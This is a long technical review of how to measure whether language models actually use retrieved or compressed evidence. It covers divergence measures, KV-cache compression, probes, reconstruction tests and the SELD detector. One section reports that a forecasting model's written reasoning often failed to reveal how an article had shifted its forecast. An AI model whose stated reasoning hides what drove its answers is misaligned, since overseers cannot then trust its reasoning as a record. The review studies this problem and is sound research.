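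Xia interprets the low full-context scores on the synthetic data as a failure to use evidence in long inputs, but a simpler possible explanation is that the model received only the end of each long input. In a larger run, Qwen3-14B recovered 0.98 of the possible improvement with 4,000-token contexts, 0.62 with 8,000, 0.30 with 16,000 and 0.15 with 32,000. Beyond 8,000 tokens, the share roughly halved each time the length doubled. At 32,000 tokens, the share was 1.00 when the evidence was in the last tenth of the text, 0.50 when it was in the tenth before that, and zero everywhere else. A model that received only the last 5,000 or so tokens would produce the same pattern. Xia set the software's context window to 32,768 tokens, which should have prevented this, but counting the tokens the model actually processed would show whether it did. Truncation is less likely to explain the HotpotQA result,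 because the models did almost as well with the full context as with isolated evidence.

The protocol compares graded answers, so it misses changes in probability that leave the answer the same. Xia also notes that the protocol can't show that a particular passage caused a particular answer. Changing one passage at a time is one way to test that.

### News articles and forecasts

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict events from news articles. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives an answer and a probability. It was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and about 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. This suggests that it relies on the articles, although questions whose answers are already in the news may also be easier.

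Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 pairs of a question and a missing article. For each pair, they averaged the stated probability over three runs and compared it with runs on the complete prompt. It moved by more than five percentage points in 460 pairs. In 107 of those (23%), the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it usually does between runs on the same prompt, so a reader who compared the reasoning with and without the article would have had little sign that the article had affected the forecast.

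The true rate could be lower. The wording measure counts shared words and character sequences, so it can miss a change from "likely" to "unlikely" in a long text. An average of three runs can also move by five points by chance, in which case the reasoning would not be expected to change. But evidence could plausibly affect a forecast without passing through the written reasoning, because the answer often seems to be fixed before the model writes its reasoning. When Sarfati and colleagues made a larger model from the same family answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of test questions.

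Adding a misleading article produced a very different result. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one for each of 489 questions. The forecasting model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it on 81.2% of the questions, and mentioned the article but resisted it on another 14.7%. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it on only 12 questions, which is 2.9% of all those where it adopted the evidence.

Sarfati and colleagues warn against comparing this 2.9% directly with the 23%, because the denominators differ. The criteria also differ. After an addition, a mention in any of three runs counted as disclosure, while after a removal the wording had to change by more than the usual variation. A made-up article that points to a different answer is also probably more noticeable than one real article among several that agree. The two results are therefore compatible. The model usually cites a striking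 new source, but its reasoning is a poor record of how much each ordinary source contributed.

Asking the model which parts of its context mattered may not help either. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) presents a method for finding words whose removal changes a model's output even though the model predicts no change. The method removes one prompt word at a time and measures the change in the log-probability of the whole response, because testing every generated word against every earlier word would take too many runs.

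The forecasting model's hidden states were more informative than its written reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that takes these states as input, to predict whether a forecast would be correct. When they removed or added an article, the probe's estimate and the stated probability moved in the same direction 83.6% of the time. In the 107 pairs where the written reasoning hadn't changed, they moved in the same direction 78.5% of the time.

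### Probes that barely need the context

Other researchers train probes to tell whether an answer is grounded in the retrieved documents. If a probe does this well, the model's hidden states seem to encode whether the answer matches the documents. Magata and Shimomura tested this in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* by feeding a model the same answers with the question and context, with only the question, and on their own.

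One dataset paired existing correct answers with false ones written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes separated the two almost as well from the answer alone as from the question, context and answer together. On questions about long financial documents, a probe given all three reached an average precision of 0.97, and the answer alone accounted for 80.6% of its improvement over the baseline. The context contributed a little. The answer alone was much less useful on TruthfulQA, whose short answers were written by people.

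False answers written by a model may differ from correct ones in length, phrasing or level of detail. If the correct answer to a question about revenue is "€4.2 million" and the false one is "approximately €4.7 million, driven by strong demand", a probe can learn to label longer answers false without using the document. Magata and Shimomura's controls support this kind of explanation, in which the signal came from the natural wording of the answers and not simply from a leak in the experimental setup. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues that reported detection scores also partly reflect cues in the question, and that these cues don't carry over to other settings.

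Comparing p_E with p_0 avoids much of this problem, because the question and any answer fed to the model are the same in both runs. An odd phrase may make the answer less likely in both runs, but it can't by itself explain why the document made a difference. It can still affect the size of that difference, so ranking different answers by divergence also requires an answer-only control.

### Does deleting text make the prompt unusual?

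A model may react to a deletion because the prompt now looks strange rather than because it has lost information. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of deleting "is" from "This movie is great", which leaves the ungrammatical "This movie great". Experiments support this objection. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) removed random tokens from inputs and found that models handled such inputs much better if they had been trained on them. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that inputs with erased or masked words often fell outside what an off-the-shelf Gemma model treated as normal, while inputs in which an editing model had replaced the words with plausible alternatives did not.

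Deleting a whole passage is less disruptive, since the remaining sentences are still grammatical. But it shortens the prompt, which may still tell the model to answer from the missing passage. A sham deletion, which removes something other than the relevant passage, can test for such effects. *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) used one as a control in a study of 64 questions. Removing the relevant passage lowered exact-match accuracy by at least 73.4 percentage points, even counting failed runs in the least favorable way. Models had previously answered these questions correctly with the passage and incorrectly without it, so the number doesn't apply to questions in general. In the study's broader comparisons, models scored about 29 to 31 points higher when the context included the relevant passage than when it didn't.

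Deletion also leaves open what the model should do next. A careful model would say that it can't tell, but *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) found that models solving language puzzles almost never did so, even when told to abstain if the context was insufficient. Their answers without any context could come from memory, inference or something else. The distribution p_0 therefore includes guesses and doesn't measure parametric knowledge alone. *Load-Bearing Context* instead removes one example that the solution depends on and keeps the rest of the puzzle.

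Replacing the evidence avoids more of these problems than deleting it. For the question about the second factory, an experimenter can change "Lyon" to "Milan" wherever the company history refers to the factory's location. The prompt stays grammatical and about the same length, and still answers the question. If the model's probability moves from Lyon to Milan, missing text can't explain the shift.

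Xu and colleagues use such edits to detect evidence bypass after a model has learned from another model's outputs. They add three other versions of each document. One paraphrases the evidence, so the answer should stay the same. Another adds unrelated paragraphs to test whether extra length or distraction changes the answer. The last removes the evidence, so the model should say that the document is insufficient. In the factory example, a model that uses the evidence would keep Lyon after the paraphrase and the added paragraphs, switch to Milan after the edit, and decline to answer after the removal.

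A paraphrase test is of little use alone, because a model that ignores its evidence would also pass. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) reports that a language agent responded correctly to 92.21% of paraphrases, but to an average of only 69.36% across four types of edit that changed the meaning. Some failures were errors of logic. For example, the agent was told that not all six sensors had passed a test and concluded that some had, although the statement would also be true if none had. It used the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, so a wrong answer after an edit doesn't prove that a model ignored the text.

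Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, measure the effect of an edit on a fixed response *y*. They subtract its log-probability with the edited context C′ from its log-probability with the original context C:

shift(*y*) = ln P(*y* | C, Q) − ln P(*y* | C′, Q).

The average of this shift over responses the model would produce from the original context is the KL divergence between the two conditions. Only the evidence differs between C and C′, so any general effect of having a document in the prompt should largely cancel out.

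They also tested whether the edit changes how the model internally represents the content of the evidence. They took the difference between the hidden states in the original and edited runs, then injected it into a run on the edited context. This restored the original behavior in 81% of cases on average across three models, compared with 21% for a difference taken from mismatched evidence and 34% for one without the relevant content. Injecting a vector therefore has some effect whatever it contains, but most of the recovery depended on the right evidence.

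Edited evidence can give ambiguous results when it contradicts what the model learned in training. If the article on Germany now names Bonn as the capital and the model still answers "Berlin", it may have ignored the article, or it may have processed the article but still given the answer it learned in training. If it switches to "Bonn", it clearly used the article. Invented people and places, like those in the questions by Tighidet and colleagues, reduce the ambiguity because the model has not learned a competing answer.

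## What does the gap between text and latent context reveal?

The gap between text and latent context is also zero when the evidence made no difference, so interpreting it requires three distances: text to latent context (E–Z), text to no evidence (E–0), and latent context to no evidence (Z–0). The table shows four cases, with invented probabilities of the answer "Lyon" to the question about the second factory.

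| Case | E–Z | E–0 | Z–0 | Lyon with text / latent / nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence unused | small | small | small | 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.80 |
| Latent context stands in for the text | small | large | large | 0.80 / 0.78 / 0.30 |
| Latent context empty or ignored | large | large | small | 0.80 / 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Latent context changes the answer in another way | large | either | large | 0.80 / 0.05 / 0.30 |

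An experimenter can decide what counts as a small gap by paraphrasing the document and measuring how far p_E moves. It is unreasonable to expect compressed vectors to match the text more closely than a paraphrase does.

The table covers every possible combination if the distance satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the direct distance from E to 0 is never longer than the distance through Z. There can't then be exactly one large distance, as long as "large" means more than twice "small". The square root of the JS divergence satisfies the inequality, but KL does not, as the factory example showed.

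The label "evidence unused" also covers a model that read the document and found that it agreed with what it already knew.

A mismatched control, which supplies the latent context of another question, helps most when Z–0 is large. Suppose a model answers "no" to a yes/no question when it has no document and "yes" when it has any document. E–Z is small and the other two distances are large, so the latent context appears to stand in for the text. But the mismatched latent context also produces "yes", so the content didn't matter. The control also helps when the latent context changes the answer differently from the text. If mismatched vectors cause the same change, the model is probably reacting to the presence of vectors. If they don't, it is more likely to be misreading something specific, such as a sentence that has lost its "not".

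If both the matched and mismatched vectors leave the model at p_0, the control can't distinguish an empty latent context from an ignored one. If the mismatched vectors move the answer, the model evidently reacts to vectors, and the problem is more likely to be in the ones for this question. The control is also of little use when all three distances are small, because another question's document is unlikely to change the model's answer about the capital of Germany. Vectors made from an edited article that names Bonn would be a better test.

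Experimenters should sort each question into one of these cases before averaging. Suppose a model already knows the answers to 90 of 100 questions, and compression destroys the evidence for the other ten. If the gap is zero on the 90 and 0.535 nats on the ten, the average is only about 0.05 nats, which looks good even though the compressor failed on every question where the model needed the evidence.

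*Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) includes the no-evidence condition in such a comparison. It samples responses with the full KV cache and measures how improbable they become with a compacted one. This loss differs from KL only by a constant, the entropy of the full-cache distribution. Most methods fell roughly on a line between the no-context results, with high loss and low accuracy, and the full-context results, with low loss and high accuracy. This suggests that compaction mostly moved the model part of the way back to how it answers without context, although averages could hide questions where it did something else.

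### Lost information and misread vectors

When the latent context fails, the compressor may have discarded the information, or the model may have been unable to read it. An identity from information theory splits the average gap between text and latent context into one part for each cause.

Suppose the compressor computes Z from E, and several documents can produce the same Z. Let p\*(y | Q, Z) be the average of p_E(y) over all the evidence that maps to Z, weighted by how often each document occurs with that question. This is the best possible prediction, from Q and Z alone, of what the model would answer with the text. For every answer y,

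ln [p_E(y) / p_Z(y)] = ln [p_E(y) / p\*(y)] + ln [p\*(y) / p_Z(y)].

Now average both sides over questions, documents and answers drawn from p_E. The left side becomes the average KL(p_E ‖ p_Z). The first term on the right becomes the conditional mutual information I(Y; E | Q, Z), which is how much the document would still reveal about the answer Y to someone who already had Q and Z. In the last term, p\* and p_Z are the same for all documents that share a Z. Averaging p_E over those documents gives p\*, so the term becomes a KL divergence from p\* to p_Z:

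E[ KL(p_E ‖ p_Z) ] = I(Y; E | Q, Z) + E[ KL(p\* ‖ p_Z) ].

The mutual information measures what was lost in compression, and the remaining KL measures how poorly the model uses the information that is left. Y is the answer the model would give with the text, whether or not that answer is true, so the mutual information covers only lost information that would have affected this model's answer. The identity doesn't hold for JS or for KL in the opposite direction.

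*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) proves a version of this identity for agents that predict from a summary of their history. In its simplest example, a fair coin is flipped and the next observation repeats the result. If the summary omits the first result, any predictor that relies on the summary loses at least one bit (0.693 nats), however much it is trained. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (Santoso, Fadil et al., 2026) derives a similar split for predicting a known correct text, but with a third part, the uncertainty that remains even with the full input. The text-latent gap excludes this part because its reference is p_E.

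To see why the gap can't separate loss from misreading, suppose that half of all company histories name Lyon and half name Milan. With the text, the model gives the named city a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. With latent context, it always gives each city 0.5. There are two possible explanations:

- The compressor turns both histories into the same vector. Then p\* is 0.5 for each city, the model reads the vector as well as anyone could, and the whole gap of 0.368 nats is lost information.
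- The compressor produces two different vectors, but the model can't tell them apart. Then p\* equals p_E, no information is lost, and the whole 0.368 nats is misreading.

The distributions p_E, p_Z and p_0 are the same under both explanations, so no calculation on them can tell which is right.

The identity also applies only to averages. Suppose both histories produce the same vector, and the model always gives Lyon a probability of 0.8 and Milan 0.2. When the history names Lyon, the gap is only 0.037 nats, which on its own would suggest that compression had worked, even though the vector contains nothing about the city. When the history names Milan, the gap is 1.146 nats. The average gap is 0.591 nats, of which 0.368 is loss and 0.223 is misreading.

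Soft compression may lose very little information in the strict mathematical sense. Two different documents rarely produce exactly the same vectors, and even a difference in the last decimal place counts as preserving the information. In practice, though, the information is useful only if a reader can extract it. Santoso and colleagues illustrate this with two random bits that a representation stores in swapped order. A reader that looks for each bit only in its original position does no better than chance, while one that sees both positions recovers both bits.

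Misreading can only add to the gap, so the average gap is an upper limit on the lost information. An average of 0.05 nats over a large sample means that compression lost about 0.05 nats or less, on average, for similar questions and documents. A large gap could come from lost information, misreading, or both. To investigate, an experimenter can train a new reader on the same vectors and measure its gap to the same p_E. If the gap shrinks, the original reader was misreading at least some of what the vectors contained. If it doesn't, the information may be gone, or the new reader may also be too limited.

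Santoso and colleagues ran a similar test on two encoders that turn misspelled text into vectors. They had trained one to predict the correct text, and the other mainly to give the misspelled and correct versions similar vectors. The two encoders were nearly identical by a standard measure of how many dimensions the vectors use. But when the researchers trained speech generators on the vectors, the word error rate was 21.5% with the first encoder and 99.2% with the second. Training a new generator on the second encoder's vectors was therefore not enough to make them usable, and the measure of dimensions had not predicted this failure.

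An upper limit on the loss also holds only for the kinds of questions tested. A compressor that discards every date in the company histories would lose nothing on questions about locations but might lose almost everything on questions about when the factories opened. Suwandi makes the same point about agents, whose summaries may be sufficient for the situations they met in training but not for others.

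Misreading can also distort comparisons between compressors. *Graph of Agents* (2025) proves that a compressor that preserves more information about the answer will give that answer a higher average log-probability if its advantage exceeds the largest average misreading possible with any compressor. If one compressor preserves 0.1 nats more than another, but average misreading can reach 0.3 nats, the other may still score higher because the model misreads its output less.

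### Measuring the gap without training on it

Zou and colleagues train on the text-latent gap, but other researchers, many of whom work on KV caches, use it only to evaluate compression. The model computes the full cache from the text, so the full-cache distribution is p_E and the compressed-cache distribution is p_Z. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026), for example, compares ways of choosing which cache entries to delete. It calculates KL from the full-cache distribution to the reduced-cache distribution over the whole vocabulary, then averages the result over the positions in a continuation.

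*KVDiagnosis* tests whether this divergence identifies harmful compression. It reports 59,800 runs of Qwen3-8B with eight compression methods, including 12,520 in which a correct answer became wrong. KL separated these failures well from runs in which the answer stayed correct (AUROC 0.869), but the increase in surprise at the correct answer did almost as well (0.853). Both measurements used the reference answers, because *KVDiagnosis* compared the distributions at the tokens of those answers.

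A high KL doesn't explain the failure, so *KVDiagnosis* also checks what remains in the cache. In 63.2% of the failures, the cache had kept fewer than 90% of the supporting passages, on average across layers and attention heads. These failures appear to come from lost information. Another 17.0% came from methods that keep an entry for every token but store it less completely or less precisely. The correct answer had become much less likely in these cases, but counting entries couldn't show how much of their content had survived.

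A smaller group of failures looked more like misreading. The evidence still had a place in the cache, but the model gave it less than half the attention (the weight with which a layer draws on each earlier token) that it had with the full cache. In 96 such failures, the researchers left the cache unchanged and multiplied the model's attention to the evidence by four before normalizing the weights. This corrected 28 answers (29.2%), while strengthening attention to the same number of unrelated tokens corrected only six. The cache must have held enough information for a correct answer in those 28 cases, although the six corrections from unrelated tokens suggest that a few of the 28 may have had little to do with the evidence. The other 68 failures remain unexplained.

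A small average divergence per token can also add up to a large total. *VeriCache* (2026) measures about 0.023 nats per token for a method that shrinks the cache to a quarter of its size. A token chosen with the full cache typically keeps about 98% of its probability, but over 250 tokens the divergence adds up to about 6 nats, making a typical full-cache output of that length about 400 times less likely. The total needn't grow evenly, because later steps can amplify or dampen the disturbance, as *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026) points out.

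*PAIR* measures the distance between predictions made with the text and with no evidence. A 32-billion-parameter model answered HotpotQA questions with the full context, and other models predicted each token of its responses. The average KL from the original model was 0.687 nats for a model of the same size without the context, and 0.289 nats for a 7-billion-parameter model with it. The smaller model had the complete text, so the entire 0.289 nats came from differences between the models, not from information lost in compression. Using the same reader for p_E and p_Z avoids this error.

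The 0.687 nats probably understates how much the evidence mattered, because the responses repeat parts of it. One question was whether Nellee Hooper or Baz Luhrmann was born first. Without the context, the large model couldn't predict the month in Hooper's date of birth, but once both dates were in the response, it gave nearly all its probability to the correct name. In a long answer, p_0 may therefore move close to p_E because the model has already copied out the evidence. Measuring the first few answer tokens separately reduces this problem.

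*In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proves that the best possible sequence of soft tokens does at least as well as the best possible sequence of ordinary tokens of the same length, because the vectors for ordinary tokens are among the options. The proof covers only one next-token distribution, and it doesn't guarantee that a real compressor will find the best vectors. A large gap between text and latent context may therefore mean that the compressor was poor rather than that the soft-token space was too small.

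### Reconstructing the input from the vectors

Another way to check latent context is to ask the model to write out the text that the vectors replaced. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026) gives a frozen model the compressed vectors and an instruction to reproduce the passage exactly, and measures the probability the model assigns to each original token. It reports this alongside the accuracy of the model's answers.

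Reconstruction tests something different from the text-latent gap. A compressor may drop the company's advertising slogans but preserve everything that affects the question about its second factory, so the reconstruction is poor although the gap is small. Reconstruction can also be good when the gap is large, as Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Progressive Cramming*. They optimized a single vector for each text until a frozen model could reproduce the text perfectly. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could hold 1,438 tokens on average.

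They then placed such a vector before the original text in HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation. Accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, with chance at 25%. The full text was still there, so the vector itself must have disrupted the model. When the researchers blocked attention to the vector in the model's first several layers, accuracy returned to normal, but the model could no longer reconstruct the text. The early processing that allowed reconstruction had therefore also interfered with ordinary reading.

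Teacher forcing can also inflate reconstruction scores. With an older version of the technique, three Llama models predicted about 99% of tokens correctly under teacher forcing, but less than 1% when they had to generate the text on their own. The remaining errors were concentrated in the first two tokens, which made everything generated after them go wrong.

Yuan and colleagues apply reconstruction to latent reasoning. Their method, ReLAT, has a model turn a question into 16 latent vectors and then predict the question from those vectors. The reconstruction loss is

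L = −Σ ln P(q_k | latent vectors, q_1, …, q_{k−1}),

where q_k is the k-th token of the question. The method adjusts a small set of temporary weights to reduce this loss, repeats the process 16 times, and then has the adjusted model answer the question. It resets the weights before the next question. ReLAT therefore changes the model while it is being used, unlike a read-only probe.

On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B solved 22 of 30 problems with ReLAT and 17 with an existing latent method that had no such check. Average accuracy across five benchmarks rose from 61.1% to 67.1%, though accuracy on medical questions fell slightly. To test whether practice at reproducing the question was enough, Yuan and colleagues made the same number of weight updates without passing the question through the latent vectors. On the 2025 AIME, this version solved 15 problems and ReLAT solved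 19. Sending the reconstruction through the vectors seems to help, although a difference of four problems is weak evidence.

Yuan and colleagues describe reconstruction as a necessary check that doesn't guarantee correctness. But it isn't necessary if the aim is only to answer the question. For the problem about 17 boxes of 6 with 4 broken items, a latent state containing only "98" would be enough to answer correctly, though nobody could reconstruct the question from it. Reconstruction is a more reasonable requirement early on, before the model has worked anything out. The accuracy gains also don't show that the answers depended on the latent vectors, because the adjusted model generates its final answer from the original question.

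### Query dominance

A latent state can contain the whole question and nothing from the evidence. This would be ideal for ReLAT's reconstruction test but useless in a system that is supposed to read documents. Teng (2026), in *GRIP*, calls the problem query dominance and defines it with two measures. Let F(q, e) be the system's output for question q and evidence e, and let d be a distance between outputs. Contrastive evidence sensitivity is

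S_E(q) = E[ d( F(q, e⁺), F(q, e⁻) ) ],

where e⁺ and e⁻ support different answers, such as a company history that names Lyon and one that names Milan. Query-swap sensitivity keeps the evidence and changes the question to q′:

S_Q(q) = E[ d( F(q, e⁺), F(q′, e⁺) ) ].

A system is query-dominant if S_E is below a low threshold and S_Q is above a much higher one. The condition on S_Q excludes systems that give the same output whatever they receive. Both runs used to compute S_E contain a document, as in the tests with edited evidence.

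Teng's main results rely on query-latent dependence instead of giving values for either sensitivity. Query-latent dependence is the mutual information I(Q; z) between the question and the latent evidence z, and it is high if z is little more than a copy of the question.

GRIP tries to prevent such copying by limiting how much information the latent context can hold. The system retrieves passages, extracts a short span, and uses a second model to check that the passage supports it. It then reduces the span to four numbers and adds random noise, so they can carry only about 2 to 4 bits of information. The model receives the full question, its earlier reasoning and these four numbers, and reasons in two steps. After each step, the system also adds the span to the context as text. The control system follows the same procedure but supplies each span as text from the start. The table shows the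 results on HotpotQA.

| System | Query-latent dependence (bits) | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy lost when the latent is randomized (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 14.8 | 68.2 | not tested |
| Control | 11.2 | 69.3 | 7.5 |
| GRIP | 0.47 | 76.5 | 35.3 |

The share of claims unsupported by the evidence also fell, from 31.7% with standard RAG to 8.6% with GRIP. The judge was the same model that checks spans inside GRIP, but a different judge gave a similar figure of 10.1%.

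The fall from 14.8 to 0.47 bits is less informative than it looks, because four noisy numbers that can carry only 2 to 4 bits can't share 14.8 bits with the question, whatever they represent. Pure noise would score zero. High dependence isn't necessarily a fault. A passage that answers a question about a company will usually name the company, so a good representation of the passage will reveal something about the question. Teng acknowledges that low dependence doesn't prove a system uses its evidence. In one variant, the model no longer received the full question, and accuracy fell by 23 to 33 points across the five datasets while dependence stayed at 0.45 bits.

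The randomization test is better evidence. It replaces z with a latent state drawn from the system's other inputs, much like a mismatched control. Across the five datasets, GRIP lost 22.5 to 42.5 points and the control lost 4.2 to 8.1. On HotpotQA, 35.8% of answers went from correct to wrong and only 0.5% from wrong to correct. The model clearly responds to the four numbers. But the wrong numbers may themselves cause errors, so the drop doesn't measure how much the right ones help.

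When Teng removed the spans that GRIP keeps as text, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 8.2 points, to about 68%. The latent states were then the only direct source of evidence, and two steps at up to 4 bits each can distinguish at most 256 possibilities. That may be enough to choose between Lyon and Milan if both are already likely answers, but not to spell out an unfamiliar name. Much of the remaining accuracy probably came from parametric knowledge and the question itself. A run with no evidence would help to show how much.

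Teng also warns that the mutual-information figures are biased, because the estimator gives a loose upper bound whose error depends on how many dimensions the representation has. Teng therefore relies on comparisons between systems and assumes that the bias is similar in each. This assumption is weakest for the main comparison, between a latent state of four numbers and representations with thousands. Comparisons among small latent states are safer. Dependence rose from 0.31 bits with two numbers to 4.73 bits with sixteen, while accuracy was highest with four. Teng also suggests shuffling the pairs of questions and latent states, which should bring the estimate close to zero. Any remainder would be a sign of the estimator's bias.

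## Can compression remove evidence without changing the answer?

Lei and Liu explain silent evidence loss with an example. A travel guide to the United States contains the sentence "Drive on the right", and a user asks which side of the road cars drive on. A compressor drops the sentence. Model A still answers "the right", because it would give that answer without any guide, so comparing its answers before and after compression doesn't reveal the loss. Model A then passes the compressed guide to model B. Model B also got the answer right when it had the whole guide, but without the missing sentence it has to guess, and it guesses "the left".

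Their definition requires that the compressed context no longer contain all the evidence for the answer, and that the model give the same complete answer as it did with the original context. The answer doesn't have to be correct. The compressed context may still be sufficient, for example if another passage states the same fact.

Deleting evidence often leaves a model's answer unchanged. Lei and Liu deleted a supporting sentence from a context and, separately, an equally long sentence that didn't support the answer. Depending on the model, 66% to 72% of the questions had at least one such pair of deletions in which neither changed the answer. They also used MuSiQue, a dataset that pairs each question with one context that answers it and one labeled as not answering it. When a model answered correctly with the first context and gave a usable answer with the second, the two answers were the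 same for 18.3% to 22.4% of questions. Some of the second contexts may contain the answer despite their labels, since MuSiQue's creators agreed with the labels in only 45 of 50 cases they checked by hand.

Memory explains few of the unchanged answers. In 751 sentence-deletion pairs, the model's answer stayed the same even though the deletion removed the only mention of the answer or of an entity needed to reach it. The models could answer correctly without any context in only 87 of these pairs. In the rest, the unchanged answer may have been wrong from the start, or the remaining text may have made it likely.

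The evidence that silent loss harms the next model is weaker. In six of ten comparisons, deletions that left one model's answer unchanged changed the answers of a model from another family more often than control deletions did. They made the second model's answers measurably worse in only one comparison. Still, one model's results are a poor predictor of another's. In *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 models the same compressed passages from HotpotQA. Compression raised the weakest model's accuracy by 23.8 percentage points and lowered the strongest model's by 0.2 points.

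Larger models can also answer correctly when supporting text is missing. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant but Incomplete*, study compressors that keep the passage containing the answer but delete the fact that connects it to the question. In one example, the compressed text keeps the fact that Southwest City is in McDonald County but omits that Tim DuBois was born there. On 102 MuSiQue questions with a missing link of this kind, GPT-5.5 was right 77.5% of the time, compared with 86.3% when the context kept both supporting paragraphs. On 184 HotpotQA questions, about a third of which had lost a link, its accuracy was 91.3% with either context, although restoring the paragraphs corrected four answers and made four others wrong.

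### Matching the length of the deletions

Removing more text usually removes more evidence and also changes a model's output more, so a detector of missing evidence can score well by measuring only how much text was removed. In *Compression-Aware Abstention*, Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari (2026) trained a model to decline to answer if KV-cache compression had removed the evidence. The better of their two trained versions responded correctly in 86% of cases. A rule based only on how much text the compressor had kept reached 93%, because heavy compression had nearly always removed the evidence and light compression had nearly always preserved it. Where the compressor kept half the text, the evidence survived in about half the cases, and the rule got 54% and the trained model 69%.

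Lei and Liu built a benchmark, SEL-Pairs, that removes this shortcut. Each pair has two edits of the same context, one that deletes evidence and one that deletes the same number of other tokens. A score passes if it is higher for the edit that deletes evidence, and a tie counts as half a pass. A score that depends only on the amount of text removed therefore gets 50%, the same as chance.

The main test uses 2,414 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Both sentences in a pair come from the same paragraph. Some questions had no suitable control sentence, which left 4,459 pairs across four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Lei and Liu fixed the inputs, the code and the two main comparisons before running any model on them.

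A second test edits the output of a real compressor. LLMLingua-2 drops individual words, so its output usually contains some words from the supporting sentences. One edit removes all of these words, and the control removes the same number of other words. Both then restore words that the compressor had dropped from non-supporting text, until the two prompts have exactly the same length. For Provence, one edit deletes a supporting sentence that the compressor had kept, and the control deletes another kept sentence.

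### Confidence and pattern

The detector that Lei and Liu propose, SELD, compares the log-probabilities of every token in the vocabulary at the first answer position. It first centers each list by subtracting its mean. If *a* is the centered list with the original context and *b* the one with the compressed context, the score is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

SELD = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖).

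This is also one minus the correlation between the two sets of logits. It is zero when one set is a positive multiple of the other, so a model can become more or less confident without affecting the score, as long as its logits stay in the same proportions.

In an invented example with a vocabulary of four cities, the centered log-probabilities are:

| Answer | Full text | Evidence deleted | Other text deleted |
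|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Milan | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Porto | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Turin | −6 | −6 | −3 |

The model answers "Lyon" with the full context, without the evidence, and without the other text. Deleting the evidence leaves the probability of Lyon at 0.992 but swaps the probabilities of Milan and Porto, both below 0.01. Deleting the other text is harmless, but it halves every preference and lowers the probability of Lyon to 0.897. JS is about ten times as high for the harmless deletion (0.026 nats) as for the deletion of evidence (0.0025 nats). SELD is 0.054 when the evidence is deleted and zero when the other text is deleted.

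Lei and Liu prove a result, their Proposition 1, that relates the two measures through the softmax temperature T. At a very high temperature, every token has a probability close to 1/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. The two distributions then differ at token *i* by about (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)/(VT). For nearly equal distributions, JS is about one eighth of the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the token's probability. This gives ‖*a* − *b*‖²/(8VT²), and expanding the square gives

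8VT² × JS ≈ (‖*a*‖ − ‖*b*‖)² + 2‖*a*‖‖*b*‖ × SELD.

The first term measures the change in confidence, because a list with stronger preferences has a greater length. The second measures the change in pattern, and SELD keeps only this part. In the example, the right side is 8 for the deleted evidence, all from the change in pattern, and 18.5 for the other deletion, all from the change in confidence. Raising the temperature alone would therefore not make JS rank these two deletions correctly.

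On Lei and Liu's HotpotQA development data, JS at temperature 16 came within 0.4 percentage points of SELD for each of the three models they tested this way. The squared distance ‖*a* − *b*‖², which includes the confidence term, came within 0.2 points. SELD's advantage over ordinary JS therefore seems to come mostly from giving unlikely tokens as much weight as likely ones, and less from removing the confidence term.

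### Results on matched deletions

The table shows how often each score was higher for the edit that removed evidence. The counts combine the pairs from all four models.

| Edit | Pairs | SELD (%) | JS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence deleted, answer unchanged | 3,057 | 82.7 | 70.3 |
| LLMLingua-2, 25% of text kept | 6,491 | 75.9 | 66.3 |
| LLMLingua-2, 50% kept | 3,702 | 83.2 | 74.4 |
| LLMLingua-2, 50% kept, answer unchanged | 1,104 | 77.6 | 63.9 |
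| LLMLingua-2, 75% kept | 801 | 89.7 | 75.9 |
| Provence | 258 | 73.3 | 60.7 |

In the first row, the drop in the log-probability of the model's original answer passed 53.9% of the time, close to chance. A score adapted from LUMINA passed 66.7% of the time. A fifth model, Granite-3.3-8B, gave similar results with LLMLingua-2 at 50%. For that model, SELD passed 83.1% of the time and JS passed 71.4%.

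The results on real compressor output cover only the cases where Lei and Liu could match the lengths exactly. At 50%, they could do this for 3,702 of 9,656 question-model pairs, and at 75% for 801. With Provence, so few answers stayed the same that Lei and Liu make no claim about silent loss.

In a real case that closely resembles the invented example, the question is whether Herbert Lang and Jason Goss were born in the same place, and the correct answer is "no". Olmo-3-7B gave that answer with the full text, with the sentence about Lang's birthplace removed, and with an equally long sentence about his expedition removed instead. JS was 0.0000002 nats for the birthplace sentence and 0.00098 for the expedition sentence, so it ranked the irrelevant sentence far higher. SELD ranked the birthplace sentence higher, at 0.0034 compared with 0.0009. Lei and Liu chose this case to illustrate the method,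 but SELD failed to rank the evidence higher in 528 of the 3,057 pairs with unchanged answers.

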